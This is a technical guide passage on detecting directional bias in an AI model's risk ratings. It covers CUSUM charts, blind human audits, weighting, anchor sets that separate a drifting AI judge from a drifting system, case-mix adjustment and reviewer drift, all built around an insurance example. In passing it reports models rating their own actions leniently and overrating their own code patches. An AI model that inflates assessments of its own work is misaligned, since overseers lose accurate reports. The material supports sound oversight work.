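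Even when outcomes cost little to collect, they can arrive too late. If the insurer learns the true cost of a claim after 90 days, the CUSUM chart that needs four days of audits will detect the half-point bias after about 94 days. By then the model will have understated total risk by 47,000 points. Using the outcomes of all 1,000 daily claims instead of twenty would save only about three days. The operator also can't simply use the outcomes that arrive first, because claims that settle quickly may be simpler or less risky than the rest.

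Automatic tests are fast, but they understate a model's overconfidence when they miss faults. Suppose a coding model gives its patches an average 70% chance of working, and 50% pass their tests. The measured bias is +20 percentage points. If a fifth of the passing patches have faults that the tests miss, only 40% of all patches work, and the true bias is +30 points.

### Reviewers add noise and can hide a bias

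When a reviewer's random errors are independent of the model's, their variances add. The running example's standard deviation of 2.0 could combine 1.6 points from the model and 1.2 from the reviewer, because 1.6² + 1.2² = 2.0². The table shows how many audits a single test would need to detect the half-point bias with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| Reference value | Standard deviation of signed errors | Audits |
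|---|---|---|
| Free of error | 1.60 | 64 |
| Average of two reviewers | 1.81 | 82 |
| One reviewer | 2.00 | 99 |
| One hurried reviewer, with twice the usual scatter | 2.88 | 206 |

Having a second reviewer rate each item cuts the number of audited items needed from 99 to 82 but raises the number of human ratings from 99 to 164. If reviewers' time is the main constraint, it is more efficient to audit more items with one rating each. Some double ratings are still useful for measuring how noisy the reviewers are.

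More audits won't reveal a bias that the reviewers share with the model. If both underrate flood claims by half a point because the rating guide omits hidden damp, the model's signed errors, measured against the reviewers' ratings, average zero. The operator can still detect a later change in the model alone if the shared bias stays constant. But if the reviewers gradually adopt the model's standards, both can drift together without any change in the chart.

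Using another AI model as the reviewer increases the risk of a shared bias. In a pediatric evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, AI judges agreed with one another more than with physicians. Checking a few reviewers' ratings against later outcomes can expose such a bias, but slowly.

### Why reviewers shouldn't see the model's rating

People who see a model's answer before giving their own tend to move towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 annotators labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations, either unaided or with labels suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The suggestions significantly changed the labels annotators chose and made them more confident, but not faster. The models' measured performance rose significantly when they were scored against the assisted labels.

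These tasks were subjective, but AI suggestions can also sway experts on tasks with more definite answers. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved experienced radiologists' accuracy.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers move 40% of the way from their own rating to the model's. Every signed error then shrinks by 40%, and the half-point bias appears to be only −0.3. The standard deviation shrinks by the same proportion, from 2.0 to 1.2, so a chart designed from such audits would detect the bias about as fast as before but understate its size. But if the reviewers start seeing the model's ratings after the operator has set up the chart, detection with the original allowance and threshold would take about 310 audits instead of 83.

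Hiding the model's rating until the reviewer has finished avoids the problem. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), annotators wrote their own marking criteria and graded an answer before the interface revealed the automated grade. They then compared the two grades, which gave the researchers both an independent grade and an opinion on any disagreement. An operator who copies this method should chart the first grade, even if the reviewer later prefers the model's.

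Blind human ratings of a random sample can reveal bias. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an AI judge gave work produced with GPT models an average of 3.85, while human raters who couldn't see the judge's scores gave the same work 3.52. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge scored both groups higher than the humans did, but the gap was about twice as large for the GPT models.

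### What goes wrong when people check only flagged items

Many organizations already review the items that a model flags, but using those reviews as audits misses errors among the items it doesn't flag. If specialists see only claims rated 7 or more, no one checks a dangerous claim that the model rated 4. In the same pediatric evaluation, AI judges asked for a pass-or-fail verdict passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians considered unsafe, so reviewing only the failed answers would have missed nearly all of the unsafe ones.

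The average error of the flagged claims is also misleading. A rating is more likely to reach 7 when its random error is positive, so flagged claims tend to have positive errors even when the model is unbiased. Suppose the ratings and reference values both average 5 before the bias begins, with standard deviations of 2.0 and a correlation of 0.5. The mean signed error of the flagged claims is then +1.5, and it falls only to +1.2 after the half-point downward bias begins. The operator would conclude that the model overstates risk when it understates it.

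The remedy is to give every item a chance of being audited, record that chance, and weight each audited item by one divided by that chance. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. In the example below, the operator randomly picks ten flagged claims and ten others to audit.

| | Rated 7 or more | Rated below 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that day | 100 | 900 |
| Audits | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of an audit | 1 in 10 | 1 in 90 |
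| Weight of each audit | 10 | 90 |
| Mean signed error of audited claims | +1.2 | −0.7 |

A plain average of the twenty errors is +0.25, which has the wrong sign. The weighted average is

(10 × 10 × 1.2 − 10 × 90 × 0.7) ÷ 1,000 = −0.51

Weighting removes the distortion but makes the overall estimate noisier, because the estimate depends mostly on the ten audits of unflagged claims. If the errors in each group have a standard deviation of 2.0, the standard error is 0.57 points, compared with 0.45 for twenty audits drawn at random from all claims. However, the operator learns more about the flagged claims, since a random sample would include only two of them on average. Weighting cannot correct for items that had no chance of being audited.

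An operator can also adjust each item's chance of being audited as evidence accumulates. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that audits more often where human labels are hard to predict. The chance of an audit may depend on anything known beforehand, including earlier audits, but never falls below a fixed minimum. On Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to estimate the average label to within a range 0.10 wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing method. The range remains valid however often the operator checks it, but the method assumes that the items and labels come from an unchanging distribution, so it suits measuring a fixed bias better than detecting a change.

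Random audits are informative only if the model judges audited and unaudited items alike.

### When the judgment changes the outcome

A high risk rating can lead people to prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a model gives each of 100 claims a 60% chance of a major loss, and the insurer inspects them all, which halves the risk. If the model was right, about 30 claims end in a major loss, so it seems to have overstated the risk by 30 percentage points. If the true risk without inspection later rises to 70% and the model still estimates 60%, about 35 claims end in a major loss. The model now understates the risk by 10 points but seems to overstate it by 25.

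A model's predictions can change the outcomes later used to check them, an effect researchers call *performativity*. In *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024) studied it in medicine, where clinicians give preventive treatment to patients with high predicted risk. The model could be checked only on untreated patients, whose outcomes treatment can't alter, but these patients mostly have low predicted risk, and the mix of them changes as clinicians' trust in the model rises or falls.

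Their solution is to compare outcomes among untreated patients with the same predicted risk, instead of averaging over all untreated patients. They prove that this works under either of two conditions. One is that, among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would happen without treatment. The other is that any difference between untreated patients and the rest at each level of predicted risk stays constant over time. The operator can't fully verify either condition from the untreated patients' records.

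Feng and colleagues then adapted the CUSUM chart. In its logistic version, the chart takes the difference between each untreated patient's outcome and the probability expected before any change, and multiplies it by variables such as the predicted risk. It adds up these values from every possible starting date and keeps the total with the largest absolute size. The method sets an alarm limit that varies over time by simulating outcomes without a change for patients with the same predicted risks. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period near a chosen level, even when the mix of untreated patients changes.

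In the simulations, more trust in the model generally delayed detection, because clinicians treated more of the high-risk patients whose true risk had changed most. An alternative chart weighted each untreated patient by the inverse of their probability of going untreated. It detected nothing in the high-trust setting, even though it used the true probabilities, because almost no high-risk patients remained untreated.

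They also tried their chart on records of nausea after surgery. Monitoring started in December 2019, with the first 200 patients as a baseline, and the alarm came in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed its use of anti-nausea drugs and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, so they couldn't identify the cause from the alarm alone.

*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2024), a companion study, compared six CUSUM procedures for monitoring a model that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Each procedure paired one of three performance measures with one of two data sources. In one source, clinicians chose which patients received a follow-up appointment, while in the other a random draw decided, with known probabilities that favoured the model's recommendation.

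A naive chart that ignored the effect of follow-up was the fastest to detect the change when the risk changed for every patient, partly because follow-up had already lowered the model's apparent accuracy beforehand. In other settings it was among the slowest. The best of the six procedures checked for predictions that were too extreme within groups of patients. It worked about equally well with and without randomization, although the recorded information has to account for the clinicians' choices when there is no randomization.

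Later work has focused on obtaining outcomes that the model hasn't influenced. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, point out that weighting fails when a hospital treats everyone above a fixed risk score, because there are no untreated patients above that score. A randomized control group solves this, and they show how to use the treated patients' data as well. But they measure the AUROC, which doesn't change when a bias shifts every prediction equally.

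*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues for a less drastic form of randomization, in which clinicians don't see some patients' risk scores but can still give those patients any treatment. These patients' outcomes then reflect ordinary care, but they lose whatever benefit the score would have brought. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) uses data from earlier trials to estimate bounds on a model's effect on outcomes. It assumes that people trust better-performing models more, and that this trust improves outcomes when a prediction is right and worsens them when it is wrong. The bounds concern the benefit of using a model, so they don't replace a measurement of its bias.

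The insurer can avoid much of this difficulty by having human reviewers rate each claim using only the information available before the inspection. The inspection then can't change the reference value.

### Using a second model to save audits

A second model can estimate the signed error of every item cheaply, and random audits can correct the second model's own bias. This combination is called *prediction-powered inference*. GLIDE's *Monitors*, a guide to monitoring software, gives the estimator, which for signed errors becomes

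estimated bias = mean signed error of audited items + λ × (mean predicted error of unaudited items − mean predicted error of audited items)

The weight λ sets how much the estimate relies on the second model. Suppose the twenty audited claims have a mean signed error of −0.2, and the second model predicts an average error of −0.6 for these claims and −0.8 for the 980 unaudited ones. With λ equal to 1, the estimated bias is −0.2 + (−0.8 − (−0.6)), or −0.4. The estimate moves down by 0.2 because the audited claims have milder predicted errors than the rest. If the second model's predictions were all one point too low, both of its averages would be off by the same amount and the estimate would not change.

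The saving depends on *r*, the correlation between the predicted and actual signed errors. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the actual errors, *p* that of the predicted ones and *n* the number of audits. If there are many more unaudited items than audited ones, the variance of the estimate is about

(*s*² + λ²*p*² − 2λ*rsp*) ÷ *n*

This variance is smallest when λ is *rs* ÷ *p*, where it equals *s*²(1 − *r*²) ÷ *n*. The number of audits needed for the same precision is therefore multiplied by 1 − *r*².

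| Correlation | Share of audits still needed | Audits for the single test of a half-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 99 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 91 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 51 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 19 |

A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of audits needed for a single test. For a CUSUM chart with one false alarm per 1,000 audits, it shortens the average detection delay from 83 audits to about 52.

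High correlations may be hard to achieve. The second model has to predict the first model's mistakes, and Gao and colleagues note that different language models often make highly correlated errors. If both models underrate the same claims, the second will detect little of the error. Reviewer noise also limits the correlation: at the 1.2 points assumed earlier, even perfect knowledge of the first model's errors would give a correlation of only 0.8 with the audited errors.

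*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, February 2026) combines this estimator with Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for a rise in average loss. The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, however bad the second model is. This guarantee requires random audits, a loss with known bounds, and a λ calculated only from earlier data.

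The experiments used one audited item and fifteen unaudited ones per step, with a 25% limit on false alarms. In an image-recognition test, the true average loss passed the tolerated level at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760 and an audit-only monitor at about step 800. A monitor without audits raised no alarm during the test.

In a second experiment, a language model began receiving questions it couldn't answer, and its average loss passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500 with the combined monitor and 530 with audits alone. Better second models led to earlier alarms. With GPT-4.1, the average alarm came at step 450, so the delay after crossing the limit was about a third shorter than with audits alone.

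These gains are smaller than the variance formula might suggest, because adding predictions widens the range of possible values, and a wider range requires a more cautious limit. An ordinary loss ranges from 0 to 1, and adding predictions with λ at 1 widens this to −1 to 2. The combined monitor also tracks the average since the start, so it is slow to detect late changes. GLIDE suggests averaging only recent batches to catch new drift.

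Zhang and colleagues monitored losses that ignore the direction of an error. To monitor understated risk on a scale from 0 to 10, an operator could instead define the loss as (10 − signed error) ÷ 20, where the signed error is the model's score minus the true score. This loss always lies between 0 and 1, and understating risk by an average of half a point raises its average from 0.500 to 0.525.

### Signals that need no true answer

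Some monitors use no new reference values. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues train a second model on past audits to estimate the size of the deployed model's error from the input alone. They track the share of new items with a high estimated error and raise an alarm when that share increases.

Estimates of the model's errors can be poor and still useful, because the monitor only has to separate likely large errors from likely small ones. On four datasets with artificial changes, the estimates explained only 10–26% of the variation in the errors. The monitor, which tracks the share of high estimates, still detected 83% of the harmful changes that the same kind of test found with true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. Tracking the average estimate instead detected 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. On US census data from different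 states and years, tracking the share of high estimates detected 48% of harmful changes, compared with 1% for the average.

The false-alarm guarantee assumes that items with a high estimated error but a small true error don't become more common after release. This assumption held in only about half of the researchers' tests, though in the others the increase was often below one percentage point. An operator can't check the assumption without new audits.

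The method has a more basic limitation for detecting directional bias: it estimates the size of errors but not their sign, and it uses only the inputs. It could alert the insurer to an increase in the kinds of claims the model handles badly. But if an update lowered every rating by half a point while the claims stayed the same, the estimated errors wouldn't change.

The operator can also ask the model to rate the same item again in a fresh conversation and chart the original rating minus the new one. The item's true risk cancels out, so the operator needs no reference value. This difference can reveal bias that depends on the context, such as models' leniency towards their own actions. If repeated ratings of an item have a standard deviation of 0.7 points in each context, the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.0. A single test would need 25 pairs to detect a half-point effect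 with 80% power, and each pair requires one extra call to the model.

The two ratings have to use the same instructions and evidence. If the original conversation contains useful test results that the fresh one lacks, the difference may reflect better information instead of leniency. A difference of zero doesn't mean the ratings are right, since the models Kaddour and colleagues tested overrated patches even in a new context. An update that lowers both ratings by half a point also leaves the difference unchanged, but re-rating an anchor set of items with fixed human labels could reveal the change.

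## When an alarm sounds, what has changed?

An alarm on a chart of signed errors can mean that the model has changed, that it now receives different items, or that its human reviewers apply a different standard. An operator can usually tell which by having the current model rate old items again, comparing errors within each type of item, and slipping old items into the reviewers' work. The remedy depends on the cause, because correcting a model when only its reviewers have become stricter would give it a new bias.

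### Causes that look the same on a chart

Suppose the insurance operator's CUSUM chart raises an alarm, and the mean signed error has fallen from 0 to −0.5. The signed error is the model's rating minus the reviewer's, so the model could be rating claims half a point lower, or the reviewers could be rating them half a point higher. The mix of claims could also have shifted toward a type that the model has always underrated. Three further measurements distinguish these causes.

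| Cause | Model's new ratings of old claims | Mean error within each type of claim | Reviewers' new ratings of old claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model rates lower | Lower | Lower | Same |
| More claims of an underrated type | Same | Same | Same |
| A new kind of claim that the records don't distinguish | Same | Lower in some types | Same |
| The reviewers rate higher | Same | Lower | Higher |

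"The model" here includes everything between the item and the recorded number, such as the prompt, the settings and the program that extracts a rating from the reply. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite an audit of three commercial systems that write clinical notes, in which changing only the AI judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

Without good records, even a large change can be impossible to explain. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of AI judges debate which of two answers was better, and the accuracy of one pair rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But when their program couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A. It kept neither the raw replies nor a count of these failures, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain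 came from the debate. Within minutes of an alarm, an operator who stores the model's version name, prompt, settings and raw reply with every rating can check what has changed.

### How an anchor set identifies a changed model

In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li considers a company that uses one AI model, the judge, to score another AI system's answers. When the scores fall, either the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. To find out which, Li keeps testing the judge on an *anchor set*, a fixed group of items that people labelled before monitoring began.

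At the start, the judge scores every anchor, and the mean gap between its scores and the human labels becomes the baseline. During monitoring, the current judge re-scores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as once for every five live items. E-processes, whose limit on false alarms holds however often someone checks them, test whether the gap has risen or fallen. Other e-processes watch the scores of the live answers for a decline. Li combines the two sets of alarms as follows:

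- If neither set raises an alarm, the verdict is "no change".
- If the anchors raise an alarm before the live scores do, or within a waiting window afterwards, the verdict is that the judge changed.
- If the live scores raise an alarm and the anchors don't do so before the window ends, the verdict is that the system changed.

The anchor items never change, so a decline in the system can't affect the judge's scores on them. If the anchors' alarm sounds, either the judge has changed or the alarm is false. Li limited false alarms to at most 10% of streams.

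Li tested the method on two sets of human ratings, HelpSteer2 for AI assistants' answers and TL;DR for summaries. Li ran each setting 60 times on simulated streams of 1,200 items, with a change at item 300. In one test, the judge changed from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised mean scores by up to 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Anchors | Live items per re-scored anchor | Runs that detected the change, HelpSteer2 | Runs that detected the change, TL;DR |
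|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 4 of 60 (7%) | 4 of 60 (7%) |
| 150 | 8 | 37 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| 200 | 5 | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |

With 200 anchors, the median delay was 498 live items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR, or about 100 and 111 re-scored anchors. The setup with 50 anchors re-scored only 45 between the change and the end of the stream, so most runs ended before enough evidence had accumulated. The largest setup was more sensitive but still raised few false alarms, wrongly reporting a changed judge in 2 of 60 unchanged streams on each dataset.

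Two older methods did worse on the same re-scored anchors. A z-test repeated on a rolling window raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams. A Page–Hinkley detector, which is closely related to the CUSUM chart, raised them on 8% and 3%, after Li had set its threshold using 60 other unchanged streams. But it detected the change to Gemini 3.5 Flash in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs, while the e-process detected it in 97% and 83%. The e-process's HelpSteer2 figure seems to exclude two alarms that came before the change.

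This comparison doesn't show that e-processes are better than CUSUM charts in general. A CUSUM chart is very slow to detect a shift smaller than its allowance, so a smaller allowance might have worked better. The e-process also had only 60 re-scored anchors before the change. It bases its bets on the average of all past gaps, so after a year without a change it would react more slowly unless it restarted.

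### Why slow anchors lead to the wrong verdict

A stricter judge lowers the scores of both live answers and anchors. If the live scores raise an alarm first and the anchor scores don't raise one within the waiting window, the company will blame the system even though it hasn't changed.

Li produced this failure by lowering the judge's scores by 0.25 and re-scoring one of 50 anchors for every 20 live items. The live scores typically triggered the alarm about 300 items before the anchors did, far longer than the 50-item window. Only the judge had changed, but the verdict was that the system had changed in 48 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 58 of 60 on TL;DR. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five live items, this error occurred in no runs on HelpSteer2 and five on TL;DR.

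A longer window also reduces false verdicts against the system. In another test, Li told the judge to reserve the top score for flawless work, which lowered most mean scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2 and 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. A window of 50 items produced false verdicts against the system in ten and three of the 60 runs, respectively, and a window of 300 items produced them in three and none. The longer window didn't increase false verdicts against the judge, but it delays the response when the system really has become worse.

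The insurer can avoid most of this problem because its live evidence arrives at just twenty audits a day, while re-rating an anchor takes only a call to the model. It can also compare each new rating with the model's original rating of the same claim. If the difference between two ratings of a claim has a standard deviation of about 1.0, as before, re-rating 200 claims would measure a uniform change in the model's ratings with a standard error of 0.07 points, so a half-point shift would be obvious the same day. This comparison doesn't need human labels, but the labels show whether the new ratings are closer to the human standard than the old ones were.

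*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) advises re-running such a set whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or settings change, and periodically, such as every quarter, during long studies. But an operator may not know about every change, and quarterly checks could leave one undetected for up to three months. The insurer could therefore re-rate a few anchors every day and the whole set after any alarm.

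### What anchors can't show

Li's experiments inserted changes into stored data, so they don't measure how the method performs in a live service. The monitor for live answers tested only for falling scores. A more lenient judge raises those scores, so it could hardly have caused a false verdict against the system in the test with Gemini 3.5 Flash. In a real service, a more lenient judge could hide a decline in the answers. When both sets raise alarms within the window, the method attributes the change only to the judge, even if the system has also become worse.

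Anchors also can't reveal bias on new kinds of items. Suppose the insurer chose its anchors before it began covering home batteries, and the model underrates battery fires by three points. The model's ratings of the anchors will stay the same however many battery-fire claims arrive. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend pairing fixed cases with clinicians' reviews of fresh ones.

Li's method pools the anchors from all topics, so even a change confined to one familiar topic can be hard to see. Separate tests for each topic would show where the change occurred, but each would have fewer anchors. The human standard can also change. If the insurer adopts a new definition of high risk, the old labels are no longer the right reference values, and someone has to relabel the anchors.

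### Allowing for a change in the case mix

If the model rates the anchors as before, the operator can check whether the mix of claims has changed. In the example below, flood claims have become more common, and the model's errors have also become more negative within each type of claim.

| | Share of claims before | Share of claims after | Mean signed error before | Mean signed error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
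| Flood claims | 5% | 15% | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| Other claims | 95% | 85% | 0 | −0.3 |
| All claims | 100% | 100% | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Flood claims' share of cases has risen by ten percentage points. At their old mean error of −2.0, this rise accounts for 0.10 × −2.0, or −0.2 points, of the −0.5-point change in the overall mean error. The remaining −0.3 points come from larger errors on the same types of claim.

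A *risk-adjusted* CUSUM chart makes this kind of correction at every step. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, developed one for heart surgery, where a surgeon who accepts sicker patients will have more deaths. They first estimated each patient's risk of death, *p*, from information available before the operation. A chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds of death then adds one of these scores for each patient:

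score after a death = ln(2 ÷ (1 + *p*))

score after survival = ln(1 ÷ (1 + *p*))

The death of a patient with a 2.5% risk adds 0.67 to the sum, while the death of one with a 54% risk adds only 0.26. Survival subtracts 0.02 for the first patient and 0.43 for the second. As in Page's chart, the sum resets to zero whenever it would become negative.

Steiner and colleagues applied the method to records of 6,994 operations at one British centre, using the first two years to estimate the risks. Without adjustment for those risks, the charts signalled unusually good results for trainee surgeons and unusually bad results for one experienced surgeon. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the trainees had operated on easier cases and the experienced surgeon on harder ones.

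For a model's ratings, the operator can subtract the expected error for each type of claim and chart what remains. If the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread in every type, this gives the same chart as the likelihood ratio. For yes-or-no outcomes, subtraction takes longer to detect a change. In the surgical example, a chart of actual minus expected deaths took an average of 485 patients to detect doubled odds of death, while the likelihood-ratio chart above took 215. Both gave one false alarm per 9,600 patients.

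### How adjustment can hide a real bias

Suppose the model still understates the risk of each flood claim by two points and has no other bias, but flood claims rise from 5% to 30% of all claims. The adjusted chart stays level because it treats −2 as the normal error for a flood claim, even though the total understatement of risk has grown from 100 points a day to 600. The adjusted chart shows whether the model has changed, but the insurer also needs an unadjusted chart to show whether the model's ratings are right on average.

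The information used for adjustment can also be biased. Steiner and colleagues warn that surgeons could exaggerate subjective risk factors, knowingly or not, and so always appear to do better than predicted. The same could happen if the insurer let the model decide which claims count as flood claims. If an update led the model to apply that label more often, the expected errors would become more negative, which could hide a real fall in the model's ratings. The categories should therefore come from a source the model can't influence.

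Adjustment can create a false signal too. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, studied an English hospital group whose ratio of actual to expected deaths, multiplied by 100, jumped from 99 to 118 in a year. Actual deaths stayed fairly stable while expected deaths fell. At the hospital with the larger jump, staff began to record fewer medical conditions per patient, so the statistical model predicted fewer deaths. But patients' average stay became longer, which suggests that they were not healthier. Mohammed and Stevens recommend plotting actual and expected deaths separately. The insurer can do the same with actual and expected errors to see which changed.

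Error that remains after adjustment may have a cause other than the model. *Predicting hospital mortality among frequently readmitted patients* uses the term "case-mix adjustment fallacy" for attributing all unexplained differences in death rates to the quality of care. Similarly, the insurer's remaining error could come from a feature of the claims that nobody recorded.

### Why disagreement needs a direction

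In November 2026, Abou Mrad and colleagues proposed using risk-adjusted CUSUM charts and related sequential tests to monitor AI judges of clinical text. Clinicians would review a random sample of cases, and the chart would track how often they disagreed with the judge. An alarm would lead to a review of the judge, the system that wrote the text, the scoring criteria and the case mix. The researchers haven't yet tested the proposal.

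The frequency of disagreement can stay the same while its direction changes. Abou Mrad and colleagues give the example of two judges that each agree with clinicians on 95 of 100 notes. The first passes all five unsafe notes, while the second catches all five but wrongly fails five safe ones. If an update made the second judge behave like the first, the disagreement rate would remain 5% and the proposed chart would not show the change.

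The clinic could instead keep one chart for unsafe notes that the judge passes and another for safe notes that it fails. If the judge gives numerical scores, the clinic could chart signed errors, which show the direction and size of each disagreement. Either method can use the clinicians' reviews that the proposal already requires, so tracking direction adds almost no work.

### When the reviewers have changed

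Human reviewers' scoring can drift while they do the same work. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* (Yeates, Moult and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical school exam in which examiners scored recorded performances between live candidates. Some examiners saw a given recording early in their session, and others saw it late. On a scale from 6 to 27, the recordings averaged 19.9 when seen early and 18.6 when seen late. The exam scores as a whole showed no such trend, so only the repeated recordings revealed the drift.

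The direction of drift is hard to predict. Yeates and colleagues describe one earlier exam in which scores rose during the session and another in which they fell, though the candidates might have differed. Hoskens and Wilson's *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items* (2001) found that essay raters' strictness drifted towards the average over five periods. When this happens, individual reviewers can change a great deal while the mean signed error across all of them hardly changes. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that scoring stayed fairly stable in mathematics but became slightly stricter for short answers in English.

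Tired auditors may be one cause. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy cases in the early morning but only 71.70% in the late morning. If an operator moved its audits to a later hour, a similar drop in the auditors' accuracy could set off an alarm even though the model had not changed. Checks for careless work won't necessarily catch such a drop. Mou and colleagues found nine image annotators who had passed attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of their sessions.

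The operator can test for reviewer drift by mixing previously rated claims in with new ones, without telling the reviewers, and comparing each repeated claim's new rating with its old one. If the random errors in each reviewer's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, as in the earlier example, the difference between two ratings of the same claim has a standard deviation of 1.7. Detecting a half-point change with 80% power and a 5% chance of a false alarm then requires about 72 repeated claims. At two a day, this takes more than a month, but after an alarm the reviewers could finish in four days by setting other audits aside.

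A small set of repeats may not show whether the judge has changed. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators marked whether rhetorical contrasts in research papers were annoying, with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator applied the label to 5.6% of recent items in the first batch and 10.0% in a second batch, labelled on a different day. Two of that annotator's repeats changed to "annoying" and none changed the other way, which could easily be chance. Because the label was so rare, most of the repeats provided little information about whether the annotator's use of it had changed.

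Hidden repeats can also reveal that reviewers have gradually adopted the model's standards, a change that may not appear in the chart of signed errors. This works only if the old ratings date from before the reviewers began to drift.

### Dating the change and measuring its size

To estimate when the change happened, the operator can take the date of the first audit after the CUSUM chart was last at zero. Noise can shift this estimate by days or weeks, so the operator should check the records on either side of it for new model versions, edited prompts, new types of item and changes in the review team. Mohammed and Stevens describe a scheme in Queensland for investigating high hospital death rates that starts with questions about the data and considers the quality of care only later. An operator can likewise rule out faulty records before attributing the alarm to the model.

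Someone should also read the audited items that caused the alarm. Steiner and colleagues recommend an independent assessor with clinical knowledge, who may recognize a risk that the statistical model omitted. For the insurer, the assessor could be an experienced claims handler who didn't rate the items the first time.

The errors that set off an alarm tend to exaggerate the bias, because the chart stops just when they have been unusually one-sided. With the running example's allowance of 0.125 and threshold of 13.15, an alarm 40 audits after the chart was last at zero implies a mean error of −0.91 points or lower over those audits, even if the true bias is −0.5. The operator should estimate the size of the bias from new audits instead. A hundred audits, all done in one day if possible, would give a standard error of 0.2 points. If their mean error is near zero and nothing else has changed,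 the alarm was probably false.

### Correcting or rolling back

If the model has changed, returning to the previous version may be the safest remedy, provided it is still available. After a year, three of Facchini's four original models were no longer available under their old names. Abou Mrad and colleagues advise testing a fallback before release, because switching off a judge that blocks unsafe outputs can itself cause harm.

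Adding a constant to the ratings is quicker. It works if the model underrates every item by about the same amount, but otherwise it can correct the mean without correcting the decisions. Suppose 750 of the day's claims have a reference value of 4 and 250 risky claims have a reference value of 8. Claims rated 7 or more go to a specialist, and the random errors have a standard deviation of 2.0. An update lowers the ratings of the risky claims by two points on average and leaves the others unchanged, so the mean signed error falls to −0.5.

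| | Before the update | After the update | After adding 0.5 to every rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean signed error | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Risky claims sent to a specialist, of 250 | 173 | 77 | 100 |
| Other claims sent to a specialist, of 750 | 50 | 50 | 79 |

The constant restores the mean, but specialists still see 73 fewer risky claims a day than before the update, and 29 more of the other claims. If the risky claims share a recorded feature, such as flood damage, the insurer can add two points to those claims alone. If they don't, it needs to return to the old version or write better instructions.

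Individual ratings can change even when the mean barely does. In Li's data, switching to Gemini 3.5 Flash lowered the mean correctness score on HelpSteer2 by only 0.008 but changed 30% of the scores. Adding a constant to every score could not reverse those changes.

Other causes need different remedies. If flood claims have become more common, the insurer can correct only the ratings of flood claims. If the reviewers have become stricter, it should retrain them or adjust their recent reference values, and leave the model unchanged. The estimated date of the change also shows which past decisions may be wrong. If the alarm sounded four days after the change, some 4,200 claims might be affected, and the insurer could start by rechecking those rated just below 7.

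### Setting a new baseline and restarting

After replacing the model or prompt, the operator needs a new baseline for the anchors. The operator has the new version rate the whole set, preferably several times, and records its mean gap from the human labels. This baseline only helps to detect later changes, so a large gap still needs correcting.

The chart of live errors should keep its old baseline, because a new one averaged from errors since the alarm would include the bias. After the correction, the operator resets the sum to zero and resumes monitoring. If the repair may have failed, starting the sum at half its threshold instead (a head start) would detect any remaining bias sooner.
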